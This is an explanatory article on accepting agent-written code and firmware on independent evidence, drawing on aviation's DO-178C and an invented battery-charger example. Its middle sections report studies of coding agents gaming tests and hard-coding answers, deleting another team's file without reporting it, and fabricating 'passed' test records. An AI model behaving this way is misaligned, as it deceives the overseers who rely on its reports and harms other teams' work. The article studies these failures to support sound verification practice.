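# Accepting machine-generated code and designs on evidence and independent verification

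## What does it mean to accept an engineering artefact on evidence?

An engineering artefact is any product of engineers' work, such as source code, a firmware image (the program stored inside a device), a circuit design, a set of tests or a document. Accepting an artefact means deciding to let it move on, as when a team merges code, releases firmware or sends a circuit board to the factory. Accepting it on evidence means basing that decision on records that somebody other than its maker can check, such as measurements, test results and reviews, and not on the maker's assurance alone.

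The idea is much older than AI. Makers of airliner software already work this way under the DO-178C standard. Ordinary software teams now face the same question because of coding agents, AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out engineering work. A coding agent reads existing code, edits files, runs tests and reports that the job is done, and someone then has to decide how much to trust that report.

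### An invented example: the battery charger

In this invented example, a company makes a charger for lithium-ion cells. A cell that overheats while charging can catch fire, so the charger has a temperature sensor that presses against the cell and a small processor that can switch off the current. The company asks a coding agent to write the firmware, with one safety rule: charging must stop within 100 milliseconds (ms) if the cell exceeds 60 °C or if the processor loses the temperature signal. Hours later, the agent reports that the firmware is complete and that all tests pass.

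Both statements may be true, but a responsible engineer would still hold the firmware back until these questions were answered. Which version did the tests run on, and is it the same file that will go into the chargers? Did they run on a real charger or in a simulation on a desktop computer? Did anyone measure the 100 ms, and between which two moments? How did the tests imitate a lost signal?

A fault in how the firmware handles a lost signal can easily go unnoticed. A common kind of temperature sensor, the thermistor, is a resistor whose resistance falls as it warms. If its wire snaps, the processor measures a very high resistance, much as it would with a very cold sensor. Suppose the agent wrote firmware that checks for an error code meaning "no reading", and a test that feeds in exactly that code. The test passes, but on the real charger a snapped wire never produces the code. It produces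 a reading of, say, −40 °C, and the firmware keeps charging the cell without a valid temperature measurement.

### The basic terms

A requirement states what the product must do in a way that somebody can check. "The charger shall be safe" is no use as a requirement because nobody can check it. The 100 ms rule is nearly good enough, but it leaves some details open. The specification collects the requirements and adds the details people need to build and test the product. For the charger, it has to define when the 100 ms begin. A sensor can lag the cell by several seconds, so the rule would be impossible to meet if timing started when the cell itself passed 60 °C. Timing should start when the sensor's signal passes the value for 60 °C and stop when the current reaches zero. The specification should also list what counts as a lost signal, including a snapped wire.

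Verification means checking that an artefact meets its stated requirements. An engineer who puts the charger on a bench, cuts the sensor wire and times how long the current takes to stop is verifying it. Validation means checking that the requirements describe what is needed in use. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, a vision paper on agents as members of engineering teams, give the traditional contrast: verification concerns whether the team built the system correctly, validation whether it built the right system. The charger's rule has a gap of the second sort. Charging a lithium-ion cell below freezing damages it, and the rule sets no lower limit. Firmware could meet every word of the rule and still ruin batteries in an unheated garage. (A lower limit would, as it happens, also have stopped the charger with the snapped wire.)

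Every test needs a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the result is right or wrong. It can be a line of code, a measuring instrument or a person checking the result against the specification. Oracles differ in what they establish. One for the charger might check that the firmware called its own switch-off routine. Another might use an instrument to check that the current in the battery lead stops within 100 ms, which would reveal a stuck switch that the first oracle would miss.

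Traceability is the set of recorded links between each requirement and the design, code and tests that implement or check it. If the company labels the lost-signal rule CHG-2, anyone can follow the links from CHG-2 to its tests and see that the only one uses the error code, so nobody has tested a snapped wire. Anyone can also trace code back to requirements and find code that no requirement covers, such as a debugging command that overrides the temperature cut-off and that someone forgot to remove.

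The acceptance gate is the point at which the company decides whether to merge, release or build the artefact. The charger has at least two gates, one where the code enters the company's codebase and a more serious one where the firmware goes to the production line. At each gate, somebody examines the evidence bundle, the collected records that support accepting one exact version of the artefact. For the charger, these are the measured shut-off times, the test logs, the traceability links and the reviewer's decision. If the agent tidies up even a few lines after the bench tests, the measurements describe an earlier version of the firmware, and somebody has to work out which of them still hold for the new one.

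### The principle

*Agentic Agile-V* (Koch, 2026), a proposed process for building software and hardware with agents, accepts agent output when it "satisfies evidence appropriate to its risk level"; looking plausible does not count. This principle combines several commitments, and a team could hold one without the others.

Anything the producer (the person or agent that made the artefact) says about the work is a claim. A claim such as "all tests pass" has some value because it helps the verifier (whoever checks the artefact against its requirements) decide where to start looking. But the verifier still has to check the claim and cannot treat it as evidence for itself. Checking it does not imply that the producer is dishonest, and the same rule applies to a senior engineer with thirty years' experience in battery chargers.

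The burden of proof lies with whoever wants the artefact accepted. This matters most when there is no evidence either way, as with the charger before anyone cuts a sensor wire to test it. If the burden lay with the verifier, the firmware would ship because it has no known faults. Instead, it does not ship until there is evidence that it works, and the verifier can refuse it without finding a fault.

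Applying that rule to everything would take far too much work, so the evidence has to be stronger when a fault could do more harm. Koch sorts tasks into four levels. A throwaway prototype needs only a quick run to see that it works, and review is optional. Documentation and small clean-ups need targeted tests and a normal code review. A new feature or a bug fix in a live product needs regression tests (tests that show whether a change broke something that used to work), security checks, a plan for undoing the change and a reviewer's approval. The top level covers security, payments, medical products, hardware and firmware. It requires traceable requirements, independent tests, simulation or trials on real hardware where they apply, and an explicit sign-off.

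The charger plainly belongs at the top level. A toy that blinks a light also runs on firmware, but it is hard to see why it should need as much paperwork, so the possible harm seems a better guide than the type of artefact. Koch proposes the levels but reports no trial of them with working teams, and leaves open whether evidence bundles would take up the time that agents save.

### The artefact, the process and the maker

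People who say they have "good reason" to accept a piece of work may mean different things. They may have evidence about the artefact itself, such as a test in which somebody cut the wire on twenty chargers running this version and the current stopped within 70 ms every time. They may have evidence about the process that made it, such as records showing that two people reviewed the specification before the agent began and that an engineer who had not seen the code wrote the tests. Or they may simply trust the maker, because the agent's last fifty jobs turned out well.

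Evidence about the artefact bears most directly on the question, but it is never complete, because no test campaign covers every sequence of temperatures, voltages and timings that a charger will meet. Engineers can estimate a capacitor's failure rate from the records of many identical capacitors, but they have no accepted way to predict the failure rate of a new program. Safety standards emphasise process in large part because of these gaps. A careful process makes some kinds of mistake less likely and gives a reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. But this evidence is indirect, and a team can follow every step and still ship a charger that reads a broken sensor wire as a low temperature.

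Aleti and colleagues define trust as a person's decision to rely on a system, and distinguish it from trustworthiness, the properties of the system that would justify relying on it. People trust some systems that do not deserve it and avoid some that do. Fifty good jobs are a fair reason to expect the next one to be good, and a manager might sensibly use that record to decide where to check most carefully. But if none of the fifty jobs involved a thermistor, the record contains no evidence about thermistors.

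An agent can produce text that resembles any of these, so the boundaries between them blur easily. Aleti and colleagues propose that developers stop trying to read everything and inspect selected signals: whether the output fits the requirements, whether the key decisions rest on defensible reasoning, and whether the agent has stated its uncertainties. This is probably the right direction given the volume of work. But on their account trustworthiness depends partly on what the system "chooses to reveal", so developers would again be relying partly on the producer's word. A log of commands recorded by the company's build server is evidence about the process, whereas the agent's own summary of those commands is another claim.

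### Where the principle came from

Programmers learned early that people are bad at finding faults in their own work. In his 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers advised programmers not to test their own programs and organisations not to test their own products. He reasoned that few people try hard to break what they have just built, and that a programmer who misread the specification while writing the code will probably misread it the same way while writing the tests.

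Large military and space programmes formalised the advice as independent verification and validation. A separate organisation, ideally with its own budget and direct access to the customer, checks the developer's work and reports its findings. NASA has had a dedicated facility for this in West Virginia since 1993, as a result of the inquiries that followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

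### Why agents make it pressing

Most commercial software never strictly needed an evidence bundle. A colleague read each change before it was merged, and that review provided much of the assurance that an evidence bundle provides elsewhere. This practice depended on people writing code about as fast as others could read it.

Nobody has measured what share of the world's new code AI writes, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), so the figures come from company statements and surveys. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure above 80% for the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.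 It counts lines of code merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to its Claude models.

Surveys of developers elsewhere give lower figures. EconoTimes reports that 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the code-checking company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes the 47% in its title from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. These figures measure different things, and "significantly assisted" could include a lot of code that a person mostly typed. They support little more than a rough estimate of half the code for the surveyed developers, and three quarters or more at two companies that build the models.

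The volume of machine-generated code matters more for acceptance than its share of all code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but someone has to check the extra code whether or not it is useful. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

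Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found much the same thing across 718 firms, using records of coding, task tracking and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the lines of code added by 30% and the number of pull requests (code changes that developers submit for review) by 23%. Finished work, counted as tasks completed and put into use, showed no statistically significant rise, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Code review, the step between submitting code and putting it into use, took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Koch uses the term "verification debt" for what builds up when output grows faster than checking, including weak tests, hidden regressions and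 undocumented behaviour.

A team short of reviewers will tend to rely on tests instead, but the agent often wrote those too. Acceptance based on tests that the producer wrote or chose is self-validation, which Myers warned programmers against in 1979. An agent told to write the charger's firmware and make sure it works will produce the code and the tests in one session, from one reading of the words "loses the temperature signal". If that reading is wrong, the code will still pass the tests. A tester reading the words for the first time might have asked what input the processor receives when a wire snaps.

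## Why is the agent's own report not enough?

Even an accurate report from a coding agent that all tests pass may give an engineer little evidence that the code is correct, because no test suite covers every input the product will meet. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a paper on checking agent-written software, uses S for the specification, P for the program and T for the test suite, which is a finite list of inputs, each with an oracle. P satisfies S, written P ⊨ S, when it does what the specification requires on every input. P passes T when its result for every listed input satisfies that input's oracle. If the oracles are correct, any program that satisfies S also passes T, but many programs pass T without satisfying S.

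Suppose the charger's processor receives the temperature as a whole number from 0 to 4,095. Two readings in a row allow nearly 17 million combinations, and a suite of 60 tests might try a few hundred of them. Engineers have always worked with this limitation, and it does little damage when the tests fairly represent the conditions that matter and nobody has fitted the program to the tests. Nobody can count on either of these when an agent validates its own work.

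### Three ways for self-validation to fail

Sion and April worry first that the agent will optimize for passing the tests. A coding agent typically runs the tests, reads the failures, edits the code and repeats until everything passes, and any program that passes counts as finished. Suppose the charger company supplies a test that sets the temperature to 65 °C and requires the current to stop within 100 ms. The agent's firmware averages several readings to smooth out noise, so it takes 130 ms to stop the current. After a few failed attempts, the agent adds a rule that skips the averaging when the reading is exactly 65 °C. The test now passes, but a cell at 63 °C still gets current for 130 ms.

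Code and tests can also share one misreading of the specification, a danger Myers pointed out in 1979. Suppose that, in both the code and the tests, the agent counts the charger's 100 ms limit from when the firmware detects the high reading, not from when the sensor's signal passes the value for 60 °C. The firmware checks the sensor every 200 ms and cuts the current 40 ms after a high reading. The test measures 40 ms and passes, but the true delay can reach 240 ms. Engineers call this a common-mode failure because one cause defeats two safeguards. Asking the same agent for more tests would probably repeat the mistake.

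Finally, the code can be right while the tests leave much of it unchecked. Suppose the agent handles a snapped sensor wire correctly but writes no test for it. The charger is safe, but nobody has evidence of that. Later, another agent rewrites the code that reads the sensor and drops the check for a snapped wire. All the old tests still pass, so the new report looks the same as the old one.

### The evaluation gap

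To find out how far passing tests overstate the quality of the work, somebody needs a second suite, written from the same specification, that the producer never sees. Sion and April define the evaluation gap as the share of programs that pass every visible test minus the share that pass every hidden test. With V for the visible suite and H for the hidden one:

gap = Pr(P passes V) − Pr(P passes H)

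Suppose the charger company gives its agent 40 firmware jobs. In 38 of them (95%) the program passes every visible test, and in 26 (65%) it also passes every hidden test, a gap of 30 percentage points. A manager who reads only the agent's reports would count 12 more finished jobs than the hidden tests support. The hidden pass rate matters as well as the gap, because the gap is zero whenever an agent's programs fail both suites at the same rate, however high that rate is.

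*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of this gap on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined them as a real user would, for example by requiring a database to join two tables and group the results in one query. The study compared the percentage of tests a program passed in each suite, so it could compute a gap for a single program. The specification already required the combinations, and a reference program for every task passed both suites.

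All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied far more, as four of the programs show.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Unfinished C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with separately built features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
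| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The program with stored answers instead recognised the visible test programs and returned their expected outputs from a table of 2,900 lines. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that handled about half of the tests. The software controlling the run kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the table. A company that accepted work by the same score would also have chosen the table.

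Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The label seems too broad, because they inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the trouble came from features that worked alone but failed together, or from neglected edge cases. They say the database was not a deliberate hack. But the motive hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to accept the database, because its perfect visible score was badly misleading.

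Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points for reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so this trend is a poor guide to the gap for a particular project. But it does suggest that a report of passing tests deserves less weight as the job grows, and people are least able to read all the code on large jobs.

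Showing the agent more tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the suite the agent could see, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

The last program in the table is a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs in an established compiler test suite, but it failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests. In nearly all of those failures, it accepted invalid code that a compiler should reject, such as a function call with too many arguments. The established suite contained only valid programs, so neither the agent nor its supervisors had seen a test fail for this reason.

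### Agents that cheat on the tests

In research on agents, cheating means reaching a goal by a shortcut that the instructions forbid or that the task was plainly not meant to allow, regardless of intent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by altering the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written specification. In one problem the correct answer was 2, and the altered test expected 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two disagreed. An agent that followed these instructions would fail the altered tests, so passing them meant that it had cheated.

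OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems from real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Others left the test files alone and wrote code that recognised particular tests or interfered with how they compared results. A reviewer who checked only whether the test files had changed would have missed the second group.

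These rates depended heavily on the set-up. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loosely worded instruction to 1% under a strict one. On the real projects with contradictory tests, it fell from 54% to 9% when the agent could end the job by asking for a person's help. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary problems, because they lost the feedback. The experiment measures how agents behave when they cannot succeed honestly. Most jobs are not like that, so the results don't show that GPT-5 cheated on three quarters of its work. But a company with a wrong test in its suite creates the same situation by accident.

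Cheating rates vary widely among more recent models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two Google models differ so much that the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

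Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than software tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, a person asked the agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An automatic check of free disk space would have passed that run.

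### Cheating that spreads

The tracker measures each model's rate over fixed scenarios, but an agent's behaviour can depend on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

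In Vaid's results, agents cheated far more often when their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Even with an empty record, which showed no earlier cheating, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Many software companies accept code on roughly this basis, and telling agents so may increase cheating that the visible tests cannot detect.

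Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The rejected code may have shown them how to pass a test that every correct solution failed. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents in a software company read one another's code in the shared codebase, so a bad solution that is accepted once can influence later work too.

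These percentages may not apply directly to a working team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a test that no honest solution could pass. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

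### Reports of tests that never ran

In the cases above, the tests did run, but agents can also report tests they never ran. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks every change agents propose to an engineering project before storing it. The system requires evidence that somebody has tested each feature, and at first agents could submit that evidence themselves. One agent filed records with the status "passed" for features it had never tested. Gorinevski lists 78 incidents of fabricated evidence.

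Gorinevski responded by no longer letting agents write the records. Nidus now accepts a test result only from a registered source, such as its own test runner. A single command runs the tests, computes a digital fingerprint of the test files and files the result, so the agent never handles the fingerprint and cannot obtain a "passed" record without a test run. Gorinevski made a similar change after an agent working on a chip design kept skipping the required checks before an expensive processing step. Each time the step failed, it wasted $100 to $150. Nidus now blocks that step until it has a record of each earlier check.

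Gorinevski acknowledges that the new arrangement depends on the test runner and Nidus itself being sound. All the deployments are inside one organisation. The arrangement also solves only part of the problem, because if an agent writes a weak test for the charger, Nidus will accurately record that the weak test passed. The company gains a true record of which tests ran and what happened, so a verifier can argue about the tests themselves.

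Asking an agent whether it did anything improper can fail to reveal cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had broken the rules in tests of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their action as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. An agent that has misunderstood a rule can answer sincerely and still be wrong. The reasoning that the models wrote while they worked often did not mention the cheating either.

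### What a low failure rate leaves open

This doesn't mean that agents usually produce bad work. In Sion and April's experiment, a strong model with precise specifications wrote programs that passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. Of their three failures, they observed only the third, correct code with incomplete tests. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for more capable models, and several current models rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios. A company that uses one of these models with a carefully written specification has good reason to expect a sound program.

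The company still has to decide whether to accept one particular program. Suppose 95 of every 100 firmware versions from an agent are sound. The agent keeps working until its tests pass, so all 100 arrive with the same report, and reading the reports more carefully will not identify the five bad versions. Suppose an independent check catches four of the bad versions and passes all the sound ones. Then 95 of the remaining 96 are sound, about 99%, and the company knows which four to send back. Real checks are messier and sometimes reject good work, but a check is useful here because, unlike the agent's report, its result differs between good and bad versions.

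An average can also hide where the failures are. Gray Swan's 0.8% is a mean over 25 scenarios. A model could reach it by cheating in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. Someone whose work resembled that one scenario would encounter cheating far more often than the published rate. The rate also leaves out honest mistakes, such as starting the 100 ms at the wrong moment.

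A rare bad firmware version can also do more damage than a rare bad part, because the company copies the firmware into every charger. If one capacitor in a thousand is defective, 100 out of 100,000 chargers have a bad capacitor, but if the company accepts one bad firmware version, all 100,000 have the fault.

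## What do safety-critical industries require before they accept a product?

All aircraft of one type run the same flight-control software, so a fault in that software is present in every one of them. Aviation regulators had to deal with this problem long before coding agents existed. They ask the developer to record how it specified, built and checked the software, and they inspect those records before they approve the aircraft.

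DO-178C is the main guide to what the records must show. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, dates the first document in the series to 1982 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software meets their rules. Developers may propose another way, but they usually follow DO-178C.

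### From a hazard to a software level

The process starts with a safety assessment of the aircraft, before anyone writes software. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The worst failure the software could cause or contribute to determines its level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
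| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, discomfort, perhaps injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or inconvenience to passengers | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The level assigned to software depends on how bad a failure would be, not on how likely the software is to go wrong, because nobody has an accepted way to estimate that likelihood. Flight-control computers typically run Level A software (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). At Level E, the developer has no objectives to meet but still has to convince the authority that a failure would not matter.

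The same program can therefore belong at different levels in different products. If firmware is the only thing that prevents the hypothetical battery charger from starting a fire, it belongs near the top. Adding a thermal fuse that cuts the current without software would lower the firmware's level, provided that whatever breaks the firmware can't also disable the fuse.

The number of objectives is a rough guide to the work involved. Level A has only two more than Level B, but it also requires more independent checking and a stricter measure of how much code the tests exercise. The largest increase is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer mostly has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. In Holloway and Graydon's analysis, arguments about the program's internal design and detailed requirements first appear at Level C.

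### From an objective to an audited record

An objective is a statement that the developer must show is true. Seven objectives concern the high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. These requirements must be accurate and consistent, be verifiable, suit the computer that will run the software, follow the project's standards, comply with the system's requirements and trace back to them. Any algorithms in the high-level requirements must also be accurate.

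DO-178C lets the developer choose how to show all this, but the developer has to commit to a method in advance. Umer describes five plans the standard requires. In the first, the developer tells the authority which level applies and how it intends to satisfy the objectives. The others cover development, verification, version control and quality assurance. Once the parties have agreed on the plans, the developer has to follow them. An unexplained departure is a finding, a problem the developer has to resolve before approval even if the software works.

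Developers can choose how they work within these limits. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects, one organised in short cycles of development and testing and the other in the traditional sequence of stages. The project with short cycles needed 76% less effort per requirement and still met the Level A objectives. A comparison of two projects can't establish that the method caused the reduction, but it suggests that the standard allows quite different ways of working. The objectives also don't require a person to type the code, and aviation companies have used code generators for decades.

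Each objective needs a record. For the objective that the source code complies with its detailed requirements, a reviewer might compare one function with one requirement and write down the version of each, the problems found and how the programmer fixed them. If somebody later changes the function, the old review no longer covers it.

The evidence on record must also be adequate. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from aviation, distinguishes the presence of evidence from its adequacy. Adequate evidence demonstrates the property in question under the conditions where the claim applies. Even a genuine log of charger tests at 20 °C may give the company little evidence of how a charger performs in a freezing garage.

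The authority typically reviews a project at four points: after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. The developer must submit at least the certification plan, an index of the exact files that make up the software, and a final summary that discloses known problems and departures from the plans. Everything else stays with the developer, available for inspection. Auditors don't have time to read it all, so they take samples. They might pick one requirement and ask for the code that implements it, the test for it, and the result of that test on the released version. If the developer can't produce one of these, the auditors have reason to investigate further. Approval then covers that version of the software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment.

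### Following a requirement in both directions

An auditor can take such a sample only if somebody has recorded the links. DO-178C requires traceability in both directions. Forward traceability, from each system requirement through the software requirements to the code and tests, shows whether anything is missing. Backward traceability, from each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it, shows whether any code is there without a reason. According to Zietsman, the links at Level A run from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code.

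The charger's trace table can be simpler. CHG-1 is the rule about overheating, and CHG-2 is the rule about a lost signal. Suppose the company has noticed the problem with snapped sensor wires, added a software requirement for it, and had the agent update the firmware.

| System requirement | Software requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHG-1: current stops within 100 ms of the signal passing the 60 °C value | SW-1: read the sensor every 20 ms | `read_sensor` | T-1, passed |
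| CHG-1 | SW-2: switch off within 10 ms of a reading above 60 °C | `stop_charging` | T-2, passed |
| CHG-2: current stops within 100 ms of losing the signal | SW-3: treat the "no reading" code as a lost signal | `check_signal` | T-3, passed |
| CHG-2 | SW-4: treat a reading below −30 °C as a lost signal | `check_signal` | None |
| None | None | `resume_charging` | T-4, passed |

The agent can truthfully report that all four tests pass, but anyone who traces CHG-2 forward to SW-4, the requirement that covers a snapped wire, will find that it has no test.

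A reviewer who traces the code back to the requirements will find `resume_charging`, which switches the current back on when an overheated cell has cooled. The function passes its test, but it doesn't implement any requirement.

Even with a complete table, an engineer would have to judge whether SW-1 and SW-2 together are enough to satisfy CHG-1. In the worst case the firmware takes 20 ms to notice the high reading and 10 ms to react, which leaves 70 ms for the electronics to bring the current to zero. A link in the table only shows where that judgement is needed. The table also wouldn't reveal that the charger needs a lower temperature limit, because tracing starts from requirements that somebody has already written.

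Some evidence suggests that the links are useful outside an audit. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed published an experiment in 2015 in which 71 people modified unfamiliar programs with or without trace links. Those with links worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. But it is hard to keep the links complete. Mäder and other researchers examined the traceability records that medical device makers had filed with the US Food and Drug Administration, and found significant gaps between what the guidelines prescribed and what the companies submitted.

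### Why unrequested code is a finding

Under DO-178C, code with no requirement behind it is a finding even if it works. This can seem pedantic in the case of `resume_charging`, a convenience that many customers would like and that somebody has tested.

The safety assessment covered only the functions in the requirements, so nobody has considered how this one could cause harm. Suppose the sensor has a loose wire that loses contact whenever the charger vibrates. `check_signal` detects the lost signal and stops the current, as CHG-2 requires. A second later the wire reconnects, the reading shows a cool cell, and `resume_charging` restarts the current. The charger could repeat this all night with a faulty sensor, while each function passes its own test and the firmware meets both system requirements. The designers may have wanted a person to look at the charger after any shutdown, but nobody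 asked them. T-4 can't establish whether the charger should restart by itself, because the agent that invented the feature also decided what counted as correct behaviour.

The company can delete the function, or keep it if somebody writes a requirement for it, explains why it is needed and sends the requirement back for safety assessment. Aviation engineers call this a derived requirement because it arose during development and not from the system's original requirements. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), a set of principles for judging other standards, includes the same safeguard. Whoever is responsible for the whole system and the people who assess safety must both agree to the new function. In some cases a developer can leave unused code in place, with evidence that it will stay switched off.

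This rule matters more when an agent writes the code, because extra features take so little effort to add. A programmer who wants to add `resume_charging` needs an afternoon to write it and may well mention it to a colleague. An agent can produce the function, a passing test and a plausible requirement in a minute or two. If the company lets the agent add that requirement to the official list, the gap in the trace table disappears even though nobody has thought about the loose wire. A sensible arrangement would let agents propose derived requirements but leave approval to the people responsible for the system. The trace links need checking too, because a link written by the producer is itself an unverified claim.

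### A worked case with generated code

Companies rarely publish their certification records, so a Canadian university project is unusually helpful. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson et al., 2025) describes software that lets a drone detect other aircraft, work out which ones it might hit and steer away. The team developed it as a demonstration, aiming to meet DO-178C's Level B objectives.

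The team made its most valuable finding before any code existed. It translated its 16 high-level requirements into the notation of Alloy, a tool that searches for situations in which a set of statements does not hold. Alloy found one in which the software would detect a collision threat but not respond. One requirement did not specify when an avoiding manoeuvre should begin, and another did not specify which of several threats took priority. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements. A test suite based on the original wording could easily have missed the problem, because that wording did not specify what should happen.

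The team then wrote 32 low-level requirements and built a model of the software in Simulink, a program for describing systems as diagrams of connected blocks. A code generator turned the diagram into C code, which made up most of the software, and engineers wrote the code that joined the parts. The team traced the functions to the low-level requirements, checked the code against programming rules for embedded systems, and reviewed and tested it. Under DO-178C, a developer may omit some of this work for generated code only after showing that the generator is reliable enough.

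All 44 tests passed, but when the team ran the software with simulated flight data, the run exercised only 62% of the statements and 39% of the branches in the file that chooses the manoeuvre. Some of the unexercised code was support functions that the generator had added, such as one that checks whether a value is a valid number. Zrelli and colleagues expected more specialised tests to raise these figures, but they gave no new figures after reporting the 44 passes. A developer seeking Level B approval would have to test, remove or justify each unexercised piece, including the support functions, which, like `resume_charging`, look harmless and are probably useful.

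The project also shows how a status table can mislead. The commercial tool that the team used to track objectives lists the output of software integration as complete and correct, with the objective "Fulfilled" at 100%. Yet Zrelli and colleagues say in the text that they did not fully carry out the integration phase and left verification of the complete system for later. A manager who approved the software from the table alone would have accepted an unfinished integration phase. The project involved no AI agent, but it illustrates Zietsman's distinction between presence and adequacy.

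### Cars, factories and medical devices

Other industries also scale the evidence to the possible harm, but they measure the harm differently. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). LDRA, which makes software testing tools, explains in its guide *ISO 26262* that engineers assign an ASIL to each hazardous event and give the same level to the safety goal for preventing that event. They then break the goal down into requirements and allocate those to particular hardware and software. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, uses Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), and IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into classes.

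| Standard | What sets the level | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | ASIL A to D, with D the strictest: how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it | A safety case, traced requirements and test results, reviews and audits, and an independent assessment at higher levels |
| IEC 61508 (industrial systems) | SIL 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest: how much the safety function has to reduce the risk | Calculated failure rates for hardware, records of suitable development and testing techniques for software, and a functional safety assessment |
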